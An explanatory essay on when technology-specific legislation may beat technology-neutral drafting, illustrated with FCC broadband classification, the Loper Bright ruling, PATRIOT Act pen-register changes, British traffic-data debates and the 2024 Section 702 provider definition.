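# Arguments that technology-specific legislation is sometimes better than neutral drafting

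## What technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting mean

A technology-neutral law, such as a ban on noise above a certain volume, describes conduct or an effect and applies whatever technology people use. A technology-specific law, such as a ban on leaf blowers, applies only to the technology, users or technical feature it names. That feature could be the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

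Legislators are usually advised to prefer technology-neutral drafting, because devices change faster than statutes do. A minority of legal scholars disagree, at least for some kinds of law. They argue that general wording leaves too many decisions to courts and agencies, and that a law tied to the devices of its day can be better because it becomes outdated. People on both sides use the terms "technology-neutral" and "technology-specific" loosely.

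### A spectrum from specific to neutral

Most laws fall somewhere between the two styles. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) illustrate this with four increasingly general versions of a safety law for a park. A ban on AK-47s is easy to understand, but it leaves visitors free to bring any other rifle. A ban on guns covers those rifles, but it is unclear whether it also covers paintball guns. A ban on weapons raises the same question about kitchen knives at picnics, and a ban on any activity that might hurt others could cover cycling and golf.

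Each step toward neutral drafting makes a law more flexible but less clear. The labels are also relative. A ban on guns is specific compared with a ban on weapons, but neutral compared with a ban on AK-47s.

Technology-specific laws are often underinclusive, missing conduct that does the same harm by other means, while neutral laws are often overinclusive, catching conduct that the legislature had no reason to restrict. But as Crootof and Ard point out, a specific law can also become overinclusive if the technology changes and the old restriction stops serving any purpose.

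Specific wording is also more common than the usual advice suggests. Criminal statutes list particular drugs and weapons because people who risk prison should be able to tell what the law forbids. Motorcycles, cars and tractors pose different safety and emissions problems, and Crootof and Ard think regulators will generally do better with separate rules for each than with one rule for everything with a motor and wheels.

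### Rules and standards

The choice between technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting is easily confused with an older one in legal theory, between rules and standards. A rule in this sense (often called a "bright-line" rule) fixes in advance exactly what people may not do, as a speed limit does. A standard states an aim, such as driving with reasonable care, and leaves someone to judge afterwards whether a driver met it.

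Birnhack (2012), writing about privacy law, equates neutral laws with standards and specific laws with rules. He starts from an example by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule looks simple, but it is unclear whether it covers a Segway.

Crootof and Ard reject the equation, and they have good counterexamples. A leaf blower law from the town of Ossining, New York, requires users to "exercise courtesy and take reasonable steps" to limit the nuisance. That is a standard, although it names a machine. An ordinance against noise louder than 50 decibels between 10 pm and 7 am names no machine at all, yet it draws as bright a line as any speed limit. All four combinations are therefore possible:

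| | Bright-line rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-specific** | No AK-47s in the park | Leaf blower users must show courtesy |
| **Technology-neutral** | No noise above 50 decibels at night | No activities that might hurt others |

Some complaints about neutral laws are really about vague standards. An official with a sound meter has very little discretion under the decibel limit, even though the limit covers leaf blowers, stereos and machines not yet invented. But a legislature can write such a law only when officials can measure the harm itself, and they have no way to measure an invasion of privacy. In fields like privacy, neutral laws tend to be standards, so Birnhack's equation of the two is a fair description of much legal practice even though it fails as a definition.

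### Why neutral wording became the default

Neutral drafting became official policy in the late 1990s, when governments were deciding how to handle the internet. In 1997 the White House warned in its framework for electronic commerce that new regulations would probably be out of date by the time they became law, "especially to the extent such regulations are technology-specific." European ministers meeting in Bonn that year pledged to aim for technology-neutral rules, according to Papadaki's 2018 doctoral thesis on data security law, *What Amendments Need to Be Made to the Current EU Legal Framework*. In 2002 the European Union wrote the principle into its main directive on electronic communications.

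In a 1998 memorandum quoted by Papadaki, the Dutch government took neutrality as its starting point but asked drafters to consider whether neutral rules gave people enough legal security. It also listed situations in which neutral rules were unsuitable, including those where the government itself might violate people's rights. Scholars and legislators still overwhelmingly favor neutrality, according to Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, a critique of the principle.

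However, Reed (2007) found in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who recommend neutrality use the term in several different senses. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, had already tried to sort out what it might mean for information and communication technology (ICT), and later scholars usually credit him with identifying four aims behind it.

One aim is to regulate effects. The law should address what people do with a technology and what follows from it, and leave the technology itself alone. A closely related aim is functional equivalence, the idea that what holds offline should also hold online. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 did this in the simplest way, with a single offense of disseminating terrorist publications that covers paper and electronic copies alike. (The example is Reed's, from a review of his work on Jotwell, a site that reviews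 legal scholarship.)

Koops's third aim is to avoid discriminating between technologies that do the same job. Birnhack observes that if a statute accepted only one kind of electronic signature, competitors would have less incentive to develop a better one, and users might be stuck with the approved kind because switching is expensive.

The remaining aim is durability, or "future-proofing," which is probably what most people have in mind when they call for neutral laws. For example, US copyright law restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed," and Congress did not have to amend those words for each new copying device.

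These aims do not always call for neutral wording. Craig notes in *Technological Neutrality*, a study of Canadian copyright law, that none of Koops's versions of neutrality requires the law to treat all technologies identically. Where two technologies have different effects, a legislature may need to treat them differently to get an equivalent result. For example, Bennett Moses (2007) writes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that it is arguably right to restrict unsolicited faxes more tightly than unsolicited emails, because the costs differ. A law that made this distinction would have to mention faxes.

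Koops describes a trade-off between making a law last and giving people enough certainty about what it requires of them now. He does not conclude that either goal should always take priority. One of the solutions he suggests is a mix of abstract and concrete rules that the legislature would evaluate periodically.

### Why no wording is fully neutral

"Language cannot be completely technology-neutral," Lyria Bennett Moses wrote in a 2005 article that Crootof and Ard quote. She reasoned that nobody can draft a law that is precise and clear and also deals with every technical variation that may arise.

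Bennett Moses showed the difficulty two years later with an example about car brakes. Suppose a statute requires every new vehicle to have an anti-lock braking system (ABS). This is unfair to any manufacturer whose different brakes work just as well. The legislature can fix the problem with a performance standard that requires every vehicle to be able to stop from a certain speed, within a certain distance, on a road with a certain depth of water on it. If the drafters choose the numbers carefully, this standard treats all existing brakes fairly.

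Suppose a company builds a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off anything it hits. The company may not sell the car, even though it protects human life, which was the purpose of the law. So the legislature makes the law more general again, requiring tests to show that a vehicle will not have a harmful collision with a stationary object that comes into view at a certain distance. The bouncing car passes these tests, but the new wording is still written for a driver heading along a road and would not suit a vehicle that moves in three dimensions.

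A law can guarantee fair treatment for every future invention only by stating its ultimate goal. For car safety, such a law would read "All must act so as to preserve human life," which Bennett Moses calls ridiculous. It does not settle how to weigh safety against cost, and it is unlikely to make any manufacturer design a safer car.

She allows for exceptions such as limits on market power, which work at a very general level and are likely to treat unforeseen technologies fairly. For other laws, she advises drafting in terms of the highest goal at which the law still works in practice, and that level may be fairly low.

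Hidden assumptions are harder to deal with, because drafters do not know that they are making them. A legislator in 1800 would hardly have foreseen that the word "mother" might become ambiguous because one woman could carry another's genetic child. Similarly, when the US Radio Act of 1927 was passed, stations could avoid interfering with one another only by transmitting on different frequencies. Avoiding interference is still a good goal, but techniques dating back to the 1940s allow transmitters to share a frequency, which undermines much of the rationale for giving each station exclusive use of its own. In Bennett Moses's view, no drafter in 1927 could have written a law that was both neutral and effective.

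She concludes that neutrality is an achievable goal for legal systems but a poor one for individual statutes. A legislature can set a fairly general goal and leave an agency with technical staff to write and update the detailed requirements. Courts can then interpret old texts according to their purpose. This is a sensible answer to the problem of aging laws, but it depends heavily on delegation, a legislature's transfer of a decision to another body, whether openly or through loose wording. Many critics of neutral drafting object to such delegation.

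### What the two sides disagree about

An express sunset is a clause that ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. A technology-specific law can also have a de facto sunset, which occurs when people move to a technology the law does not name. The legal scholar Paul Ohm counts this as a benefit of specific wording.

After a law passes, a court, an agency, a prosecutor or a company that has to comply will eventually need to decide how it applies to a device its drafters never imagined. Neutral wording gives these interpreters more discretion, while specific wording tends to keep the device outside the law until the legislature acts. Interpreters can see the device in use, but legislators were chosen by voters, so Birnhack's observation that neutral wording shifts some power to the courts can serve as an objection to neutral drafting.

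People also disagree about how openly a legislature should make its choices. General wording helps those who disagree about particular cases agree on a text. Crootof and Ard, who regard the ability to postpone hard questions as a strength of neutral rules, mention the proposal that all weapons should remain under "meaningful human control," a phrase that may win some consensus among states even though they understand it very differently. A critic could reply that the states would not have decided anything yet, and that whoever applies the phrase later will make the real decision with less public attention.

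Specific drafting works well if legislatures revisit old laws. If they do not, people move to whatever the law does not mention, and Crootof and Ard think this outcome is more likely because statutes are hard to revise in practice. They also see a similar danger in neutral drafting, because legislators may be reluctant to reopen a broad law that already seems to cover a subject, even after it has started to work badly.

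Finally, the fallback position is the legal position that remains when a law lapses or no longer fits the technology in use. It can favor either side of a dispute, so the same person could easily welcome it in one case and regret it in another. If a ban on one weapon doesn't cover its successor, people may be free to carry the new weapon. If a statute that lets the police intercept telephone calls doesn't cover a newer form of communication, the police may have to ask the legislature for a new power.

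## The argument that neutral wording moves decisions to courts and agencies

In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack (2012) describes a division of labor in which the legislature writes a general rule in advance and courts supply the details later, case by case. Critics of neutral drafting object that those details often include the main policy question.

### How interpreters end up making policy

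A regulated company's lawyers may have to decide what a general rule means for a new product before any official has looked at it. Whoever interprets the rule usually compares the new technology with an older one whose legal position is already clear. But more than one comparison is often reasonable, and the choice between them can decide the case.

This happened in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2014. Aereo rented out small antennas that let subscribers record television broadcasts and send them to their own devices over the internet. Its lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a digital video recorder, which courts had already found lawful. The majority compared it to cable television, because Aereo made money from other people's programs, and ruled against the company. The dissent compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers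 a library card, which would make the customers responsible for any infringement.

Each comparison was partly true of Aereo. To choose one, the justices had to decide which features of the service mattered, and the answer depends partly on what a person thinks copyright law is for. Crootof and Ard accept that this judgment is partly subjective, but not hopelessly so. They want interpreters to explain openly why they chose one analogy over another. Critics of neutral drafting would rather have legislators make the choice.

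An early choice can also be hard to undo. For example, companies can now switch off some household appliances remotely. If someone is hurt as a result and sues for negligence, Crootof and Ard expect courts to consider comparing the company to a landlord, a public utility or a repossession agent. Each comparison would give the company a different duty to its customers. The first rulings would influence what companies and consumers expect, making it harder for later courts to rule differently.

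A legislature can state a law's purpose to guide the courts and agencies that interpret it, but this does not always work. US courts widely agree that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, is meant to protect free speech. Airbnb has nevertheless invoked it to challenge restrictions on short-term rentals.

### Why legislators may want vague wording

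Legislators may knowingly leave a decision to a court or agency. Each side of a dispute can vote for a phrase like "meaningful human control" and hope that whoever interprets it will share its view.

Legislators may also know too little to decide. Crootof and Ard think a neutral rule is useful when legislators are worried about a technology but can't yet tell how likely or widespread the harm will be. The rule can prohibit obviously harmful conduct while legislators gather information, and they can write more specific rules later.

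A legislature that uses vague wording while it waits for evidence plans to return to the subject. If it uses vague wording because its members disagree, they may be reluctant to return, because that would reopen the argument the wording was meant to settle.

### What critics object to

Some object to neutral wording on grounds of accountability. Birnhack observes that people who believe lawmaking should remain with the legislature tend to favor specific laws because they leave judges a narrower role. Paul Ohm argues similarly that if executive branch officials cannot stretch an old law to cover a new technology, Congress has to consider the technology in an open process in which the public can take part.

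This view of Congress is somewhat optimistic. Crootof and Ard warn that narrow laws can pass with little public attention after lobbying by a well-informed industry. Still, legislators have to vote on such a law, and voters can hold them responsible for it.

Critics also worry that people may find out what a general rule requires only after they have acted, as Aereo did. Birnhack suggests that developers who can't tell how the law will treat a new technology might decide not to pursue it. He adds that only empirical research could show whether this happens, and that the effect would depend on whether the law restricts or permits the technology.

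Different interpreters can read the same neutral wording differently. One regulator could reasonably treat Uber as a taxi service while another treated it as a data company. The same office's interpretation can also change when new people take charge, and internet regulation in the United States is an unusually clear example.

### Broadband and the Telecommunications Act of 1996

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications in the United States under a 1934 law. It has the most power over "common carriers" such as telephone companies, which must charge reasonable rates and let other carriers connect to their networks. In 1996 Congress updated the law for the internet and defined two kinds of service. Companies that offer a "telecommunications service" are common carriers, while those that offer only an "information service" are not, and the FCC has much less power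 over them.

The act defines a telecommunications service as the offering of telecommunications to the public for a fee, "regardless of the facilities used." Telecommunications means transmitting information the user has chosen between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An information service is the "offering of a capability" for activities such as storing, processing or retrieving information via telecommunications. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, summed up the difference in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) by saying that only an information service manipulates data.

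These definitions are a good example of neutral drafting because they apply to whatever equipment a company uses. Congress has used similar language elsewhere in the same part of the law, where a definition covering audio and video services for prison inmates applies "regardless of technology used," according to the official text on GovInfo.

However, the two categories suited the internet of the 1990s better than what followed. Most people then reached the internet by dialing an access provider over a telephone line, and the provider was usually a separate business from the telephone company. The FCC could therefore classify their services separately. In 1998 it said that internet access was an information service, and it classified DSL, a faster way for telephone companies to send data over their lines, as a telecommunications service.

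Cable companies then began selling internet access over their own lines. In 2002 the FCC decided that this was a single, integrated information service. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2005 in *Brand X*. It found the word "offering" ambiguous. A cable company could be offering its customers only internet access, or it could also be offering the high-speed transmission that made the access possible.

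Courts at the time followed the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case. If a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge, even if the judges would have read it differently. *Brand X* also allowed the FCC to change its position later if the new reading was reasonable and the agency justified the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

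The definition became much more important when the FCC took up net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or discriminate against lawful content and services. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers. Anyone who wanted net neutrality rules without a new act of Congress now had to show that broadband was a telecommunications service. The FCC changed its answer three times in nine years:

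| FCC decision | Classification of internet access | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service, with net neutrality rules | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service, without those rules | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service, with the rules restored | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

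Congress did not rewrite the definitions during this period. Control of the FCC changed with the presidency, and the classification changed with it. *Chevron* allowed the D.C. Circuit to uphold opposite readings of the same words within three years.

The FCC also made much finer choices than the table shows. When it reclassified broadband in 2024, it used a separate power in the law to exempt providers from most common-carrier requirements, including rate regulation, and so in effect designed special rules for broadband.

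Congress had chances to settle the matter through bills that never became law. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2022 bill that would have named broadband in the definition of a telecommunications service. Earlier bills would have written basic net neutrality rules into law while barring the FCC from treating broadband as telecommunications. Either approach would have been more specific than the 1996 wording and would have required legislators to take a position.

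### What Loper Bright changed

Under *Chevron*, courts treated ambiguity in a statute as an implied grant of power to the agency. In June 2024, two months after the FCC's latest reversal, the Supreme Court rejected this idea in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, requires courts to decide questions of law for themselves. Judges must now look for the best reading of the statute rather than accept any reasonable interpretation by an agency.

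The Sixth Circuit applied this approach to broadband in January 2025 and decided that broadband was an information service. The judges relied heavily on the words "offering of a capability." In their view, a provider meets this definition if it gives its customers the ability to retrieve or process information, such as by letting them stream a film stored on Netflix's servers, even if it doesn't retrieve or process any information itself.

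The FCC objected that this reading would also cover telephone service, since people use telephones to get information from others. The court replied that the statute refers to interaction with stored data, whereas a telephone company only transmits what a speaker creates during the call. The court also supported its reading with the FCC's position for most of the two decades after 1996 and a passage of the act that favors an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation."

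The court described its reading as plain, but at the October 2024 hearing one of the judges had called the extent of the FCC's authority a "close call," according to *MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule (FCC 24-52)* (2024), a case page from the legal news service Law360.

Agencies can still influence the courts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025), a law firm analysis, explains that an agency's view may persuade judges if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the agency's earlier statements. The FCC's view had not been consistent, and the Sixth Circuit wrote that *Loper Bright* allowed the court to "end the FCC's vacillations."

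A legislature that uses vague wording still leaves a decision to others, but a judge is now more likely to make the final one. This should make the law more stable, because commissioners appointed to the FCC by a new president would have to convince a court that their reading of the statute was the best one. But three appeals judges seem no more accountable to voters than the FCC was, since commissioners at least change after elections.

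*Loper Bright* also weakens one advantage of neutral drafting, that an agency can adapt old words to new technology. The Sixth Circuit looked for the statute's ordinary meaning when Congress adopted it, and used dictionaries from the 1990s to define "capability." A neutral definition can still cover things invented after 1996. But if an agency reinterprets the definition because the technology has changed, a court may now count the agency's earlier statements against it.

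A past victory in court may not protect an agency's next decision. *Loper Bright* preserved earlier rulings that specific agency actions were lawful, but the Sixth Circuit read this narrowly. It held that *Brand X* protected the FCC's 2002 decision on cable but did not settle what the same words meant for a 2024 order. The Congressional Research Service concludes that agencies issuing new rules may face challenges even when they rely on legal theories that courts once accepted. It also notes that Congress could change an agency's powers by statute or require courts to defer to agencies again.

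The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the broadband case in March 2025. That August, public interest groups called the ruling "spectacularly wrong" but decided not to take it to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's case page *In re: MCP No. 185*. Net neutrality is now largely a matter for the states. California, Washington and New York had rules by early 2025. The FCC probably can't override them, because federal appeals courts have said it may not preempt state rules in an area where it has no authority.

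### Specific laws also need interpreters

Defenders of neutral drafting can reply that courts have to fill gaps in specific laws too. In 1916 a federal court in Montana had to decide whether a statute that let the government seize wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas also covered a smuggler's automobile. If the point of the law was to punish people for transporting liquor, there was a good argument for including automobiles, but the court decided that the law did not apply.

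Communications laws have caused similar trouble. Birnhack notes that US courts struggled to fit cordless phones into older surveillance statutes, and that Israeli courts have had to ask whether an email is still in transit if its recipient has not yet opened the mailbox.

These cases show that laws naming a technology still need interpretation, but they are weaker evidence that specific and neutral laws give interpreters equal power. The word "wagon" gave the Montana court an easy reason to leave automobiles to the legislature. If the statute had said "any means of transport," the court could hardly have excluded them.

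Broadband also seems a less simple argument for specific wording than it first appears. The Supreme Court found the ambiguity in the word "offering," not in the phrase "regardless of the facilities used." If Congress had applied the common-carrier rules only to "telephone service," broadband would probably have stayed outside those rules until Congress acted, and the FCC could not have reversed itself so often. But there would also have been no net neutrality rules in 2015. Whether that would have been better depends on one's views of net neutrality and of who should have decided.

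Lawmakers can also limit who may interpret a law, and how, without naming a technology. Crootof and Ard note that the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The treaty behind the World Trade Organization gives two of the organization's bodies exclusive authority to adopt interpretations of it. These provisions directly address who decides, and drafters could attach them to neutral or technology-specific rules.

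### When delegation is a sound choice

A stronger reply is that legislators are sometimes the wrong people to decide. Crootof and Ard give the example of whether speed limits should apply to driverless cars. There may be good reason to exempt the cars if the limits exist because human drivers react slowly, but not if they exist to save fuel. A court could apply the existing limits but has no general authority to write better ones. A legislature has that authority but lacks an agency's technical knowledge. Even the US agency responsible for road safety may know relatively little about robotics.

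Congress has long responded to this problem by creating specialized agencies. It set up its first independent agency to regulate competition among railroads, because the work required expertise and quick decisions, and it later put a separate commission in charge of radio. When Congress delegates deliberately, it chooses who will decide and can tell that body what to consider. Delegation is much harder to defend as a deliberate choice when it results from an ambiguous word that legislators may not have noticed.

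The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is an example of open delegation. It generally prohibits people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but they can request exemptions in a review held every three years. According to Crootof and Ard, these reviews had produced exemptions for fourteen classes of works by 2021, although many scholars think the process serves the public poorly. Critics still know when the next review will take place and where to send their objections.

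Patent law is probably the strongest example in favor of a neutral statute with expert interpreters. US patent law covers "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter," and it has survived the move from mechanical inventions to electronics and biotechnology. The Patent Office and the courts make it more specific by asking, for instance, what a person with ordinary skill in the relevant field would know. Birnhack thinks this sort of division of labor answers some of the criticism of neutral laws, because later decisions gradually make the general wording more certain.

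But patent law rewards inventors, and uncertainty about a reward is less troubling than uncertainty about a prohibition. Birnhack prefers specific wording for restrictive laws that might discourage speech or innovation. The case for leaving details to an interpreter is weaker when people may be penalized for misreading the law.

### Kerr and Solove on courts and legislatures

In the mid-2000s, the American legal scholars Orin Kerr and Daniel Solove disagreed about whether courts or legislatures are better at dealing with new technology. They were writing about the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures." That wording is so general that judges have had to decide what it means for each new method of investigation.

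Kerr argued in 2004 that courts should "place a thumb on the scale in favor of judicial caution" while a technology is changing. He suggested they consider letting legislatures write the main rules for police investigations that involve it. His position is close to the argument for specific drafting, since he wanted judges not to stretch a general text when elected representatives could write a more suitable rule.

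Solove replied in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference* (2005). He agreed that federal statutes were replacing the Fourth Amendment in many areas and were better than no protection at all. But he thought Congress had stepped in because the courts had left people unprotected, and that this did not justify the courts in continuing to leave them unprotected. In his view, Kerr's reasons for trusting legislatures had little support in theory or practice, and the rules legislatures wrote fell short of Fourth Amendment protection.

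The history in Solove's article gives each of them some support. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that wiretapping was not a search because the police had not entered anyone's home, and it did not reverse that decision until 1967. Congress passed the Wiretap Act only a year later, and Solove acknowledges that in many circumstances the act protects people better than the Fourth Amendment does. That supports Kerr's side, but the act's drafters used the Court's recent decisions as a guide, so it is hard to give Congress all the credit.

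The courts' record after 1967 was also mixed. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a customer's bank records, and in 1979 that it did not protect the telephone numbers a person dialed. In both cases, it reasoned that people had already shared the information with a company. The same general wording that had allowed the Court to extend privacy protection to wiretaps left it free to deny that protection to bank records and dialed numbers.

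Kerr did not want courts to stay out of the field forever. Birnhack describes Kerr's later proposal for how judges could apply the Fourth Amendment to the internet in a technology-neutral way. Kerr's disagreement with Solove is mostly about what should happen until a legislature acts. This matters because if judges wait for a legislature that never acts, the police can use a new surveillance method without any constitutional limit.

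## The argument that neutral wording hides policy choices: surveillance law

Governments often present new surveillance laws as updates that merely apply an old rule to new equipment. Some critics of neutral drafting think this can conceal a major decision. If legislators reword a telephone law to cover every kind of communication, the police may gain access to far more revealing information, even though nobody has openly argued that they should have it.

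Traffic data is data about a communication, such as its origin, destination and time, as opposed to its content. In *Questioning Lawful Access to Traffic Data*, Escudero-Pascual and Hosein (2004) argued that governments were using neutral language to extend this legal category from telephones to the internet without acknowledging that the data had become much more sensitive.

### What traffic data discloses

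In the telephone era, the law treated the content of a call as sensitive. Investigators needed a warrant to listen in, issued by a judge in the United States or a politician in Britain. They could get call records much more easily, partly because they seemed less invasive and partly because telephone companies already kept them. A typical record listed the date, time and length of a call and the two numbers.

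International bodies later adopted definitions of traffic data that fit any network. For example, the Group of Eight (G8), a forum of large economies, used the phrase "non-content information recorded by network equipment." Escudero-Pascual and Hosein examined real logs, with identifying details removed, to see what such wording would cover.

Escudero-Pascual and Hosein began with dial-in logs, which they consider only mildly more sensitive than telephone records. Dial-up internet providers used these logs to record the start and end of each customer's session. One log in the article shows an account name, a call from a Cambridge number to a London number, the address the computer used online and a session of 21 seconds. That is not much more than a telephone bill shows, but the log is tied to a person's account rather than to a telephone, so the provider can see where its customers travel.

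Wireless network logs disclose more than telephone call records. A laptop has to register with a nearby access point before it can send anything, and one access point may cover an area as small as an airport lounge. The network logs the time, the access point and a number unique to the laptop. Using such logs, Escudero-Pascual and Hosein found moments when two people were alone within range of an access point, and could tell whether the two had arrived together. Someone with enough of these logs could map people's relationships. Call records don't show who was in a room with whom, even though a lawyer might compare registration to a telephone call between the laptop and the access point.

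Search requests were the most revealing. Search engines commonly put a user's keywords into the address of the results page, so a log of requested pages also records what people were looking for. In one example, a user searched for information about London railways and, soon after, about a union strike. An investigator might infer that the user was planning something. Such inferences could be badly wrong, since a person who searches for "child pornography" may be looking for studies of its effects.

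These examples show that a single legal category could include records as different as a telephone bill and a list of someone's searches, but not how often investigators would learn something so personal from traffic data. Escudero-Pascual and Hosein also suggest that traffic data may reveal more than content does, because people choose what to say in a conversation but disclose their movements and interests to machines simply by using them.

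That claim has become more plausible since 2004. In *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance* (2013), Hosein and Palow pointed out that mobile networks log the location of anyone who carries a phone. They also found that countries writing new surveillance laws were still borrowing language from the 1990s.

Governments knew that traffic data could be used to build a profile of someone's interests and associates. The official commentary on the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which defines traffic data by features such as a message's origin, route, size and duration, says so. It also says countries should consider this risk when they choose safeguards, but the treaty does not require any particular safeguard. Canada's government, citing its plan to ratify the treaty, then proposed a standard for internet traffic data close to the one for telephone records. Escudero-Pascual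 and Hosein call this disingenuous, because the Canadian officials behind the proposal had helped draft the treaty.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

American officials were asking for neutral surveillance laws before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In July 2000 John Podesta, President Clinton's chief of staff, announced a plan to replace "hardware specific" language in the statutes with rules that were "technologically neutral." Congress made two such changes in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001.

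One change concerned pen registers, which were originally devices that recorded the numbers someone dialed on a telephone. Since 1986 the police have needed a court order to use one. The order is easy to get, because they only have to show that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. The 2001 act rewrote the definition to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information." In *Government Surveillance of Internet Communications*, a law review comment on the act, Dean describes this as an expansion of pen register orders to computer networks.

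The police still may not use a pen register order to collect content, but the new definition left it unclear how much of a web address counts as content. A federal appeals court later said in a footnote that collecting the addresses of individual pages might raise greater constitutional problems than collecting the numerical addresses of websites. A page address can show which newspaper article someone read, while the numerical address shows only that they visited the newspaper's site.

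The word "signaling" in the amended definition also mattered for location tracking. In 1994 Congress had said that the police could not use pen register authority alone to find out where a telephone subscriber was. But a 2005 Justice Department manual suggested that the amended definition covered all the non-content information that passes between a cell phone and a tower. This reading, which apparently contradicted the 1994 rule, implied that the police could track a phone's location in real time with only a pen register order, as Christopher Izant notes in the *Harvard National Security Journal* (2016).

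The PATRIOT Act's other change reduced the protection for internet use over cable to the telephone level. Congress had protected cable records more strongly than telephone records because viewing habits are sensitive. When cable companies began selling internet access, their customers' traffic data seemed to fall under the stronger rule, while dial-up users had only the weaker one.

It was reasonable to want to remove this difference, since two people visiting the same website could have different legal protection if only one used a cable modem. But Congress could have removed it by raising the protection for telephone customers. Neutrality was a reason for having a single rule, but it didn't justify choosing the weaker one.

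The government was open about its aims. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2001 that agents would use "new, technologically neutral standards for intelligence gathering" to pursue terrorists on the internet. Goitein (2026), who directs a national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, said in Senate testimony that Congress passed the 341-page act one day after its introduction, before many members had time to read it. The rush after the attacks probably did more than the drafting style to prevent a debate about cable records.

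### The British debate on web addresses

The British Parliament had more time to discuss the same question when it considered the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. In the House of Lords, the Earl of Northesk complained that the bill's drafters were trying so hard to be technology-neutral that they seemed ignorant of how current technology worked. At times, he said, the bill "pretends that there is no technology at all."

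The definition of traffic data went through many versions during the "Big Browser" debates. The final version includes the source and destination of a communication and the name of the computer that hosts a website. It excludes the particular page or file a person asks for, which gets the stronger legal protection given to content. Search terms should also get this protection, since they appear in the later part of a web address.

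This result supports the critics of neutral drafting. Legislators had to discuss how web addresses work, and their definition separated the less revealing part of an address from the more revealing part. But the definition didn't protect people much, because the British law placed weak limits on access to traffic data and many government agencies could obtain it. Police and intelligence services also proposed making internet providers keep some logs for as long as seven years. The United States had a looser definition, but it placed stronger limits on access and did not require providers to keep logs.

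### The 2024 change to Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a more recent American law, is a better example of general wording that concealed a policy choice. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 defined "electronic surveillance" in terms of the communications technology of its day. By 2007 the technology had changed so much that the government needed individual court orders to collect many foreigners' communications from American providers. Officials asked Congress to "modernize" the act by loosening its restrictions, according to Goitein, and Congress created Section 702 in 2008.

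The government can demand help only from an "electronic communication service provider." Until 2024 that term meant telephone companies, email and data storage services, and any other communication service provider with access to communications. In 2022 a company asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to modify an order requiring its help. It accepted that the definition covered some of its services but argued that it did not cover others.

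The court agreed. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022), the judge considered the disputed services separately from the rest of the company's business. To qualify as an electronic communication service, they would have had to let users send or receive communications. The judge cited earlier decisions holding that a cell phone does not provide such a service merely because its owner can use one on it. According to a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, he also found that the company did not have access to communications when it provided the disputed services.

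Officials removed the company's name and the nature of its services before they published the opinion. The government appealed and lost in 2023.

Up to this point, the case had gone much as critics of neutral drafting would wish. The courts declined to stretch the old words, so the government had to ask Congress for a new power. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and added a new category of provider to the definition:

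| | Existing category | Category added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who it covers** | "Any other communication service provider" | "Any other service provider" |
| **What the provider must have access to** | Communications, as they are transmitted or stored | Equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications |
| **Exceptions** | None | Businesses that are mainly public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments |

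The most important difference may be that the new wording omits the word "communication," which is easy to overlook. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) mistakenly includes the word in one passage but gives the new wording correctly in a later one. Congress also added "custodian" to the list of people within a company whom the definition covers, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for this part of the law.

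Critics warned that the government could now require almost any business with access to a hard drive to help, including commercial landlords. The Intercept (2024) suggested that even the cleaning staff at the *New York Times* might meet the definition. These warnings are about what the wording allows and aren't evidence that the government has used the power so broadly. The Justice Department promised to use it only on the type of company in the court case. Senator Ron Wyden replied that the promise was "worth nothing," because it did not bind even the administration that made it, let alone later ones.

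The type of company was secret until the *New York Times* reported in April 2024 that the case was about a data center for cloud computing. Several senators said or implied the same during the debate. Congress could therefore have solved the government's problem by adding data centers to the list.

Goitein says the administration pressed for overbroad wording to obscure which type of provider was involved. The Intercept puts more of the responsibility on House Republicans, who wrote the amendment. Attorney General Merrick Garland told Congress the amendment was merely "technical."

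Section 702 was about to expire, which made senators reluctant to hold up the bill. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, admitted that the definition "could have been drafted better" but asked his colleagues to pass the bill and promised to improve the definition later. He then proposed limiting the new category to "the type of service at issue in the covered opinions," meaning the secret court rulings.

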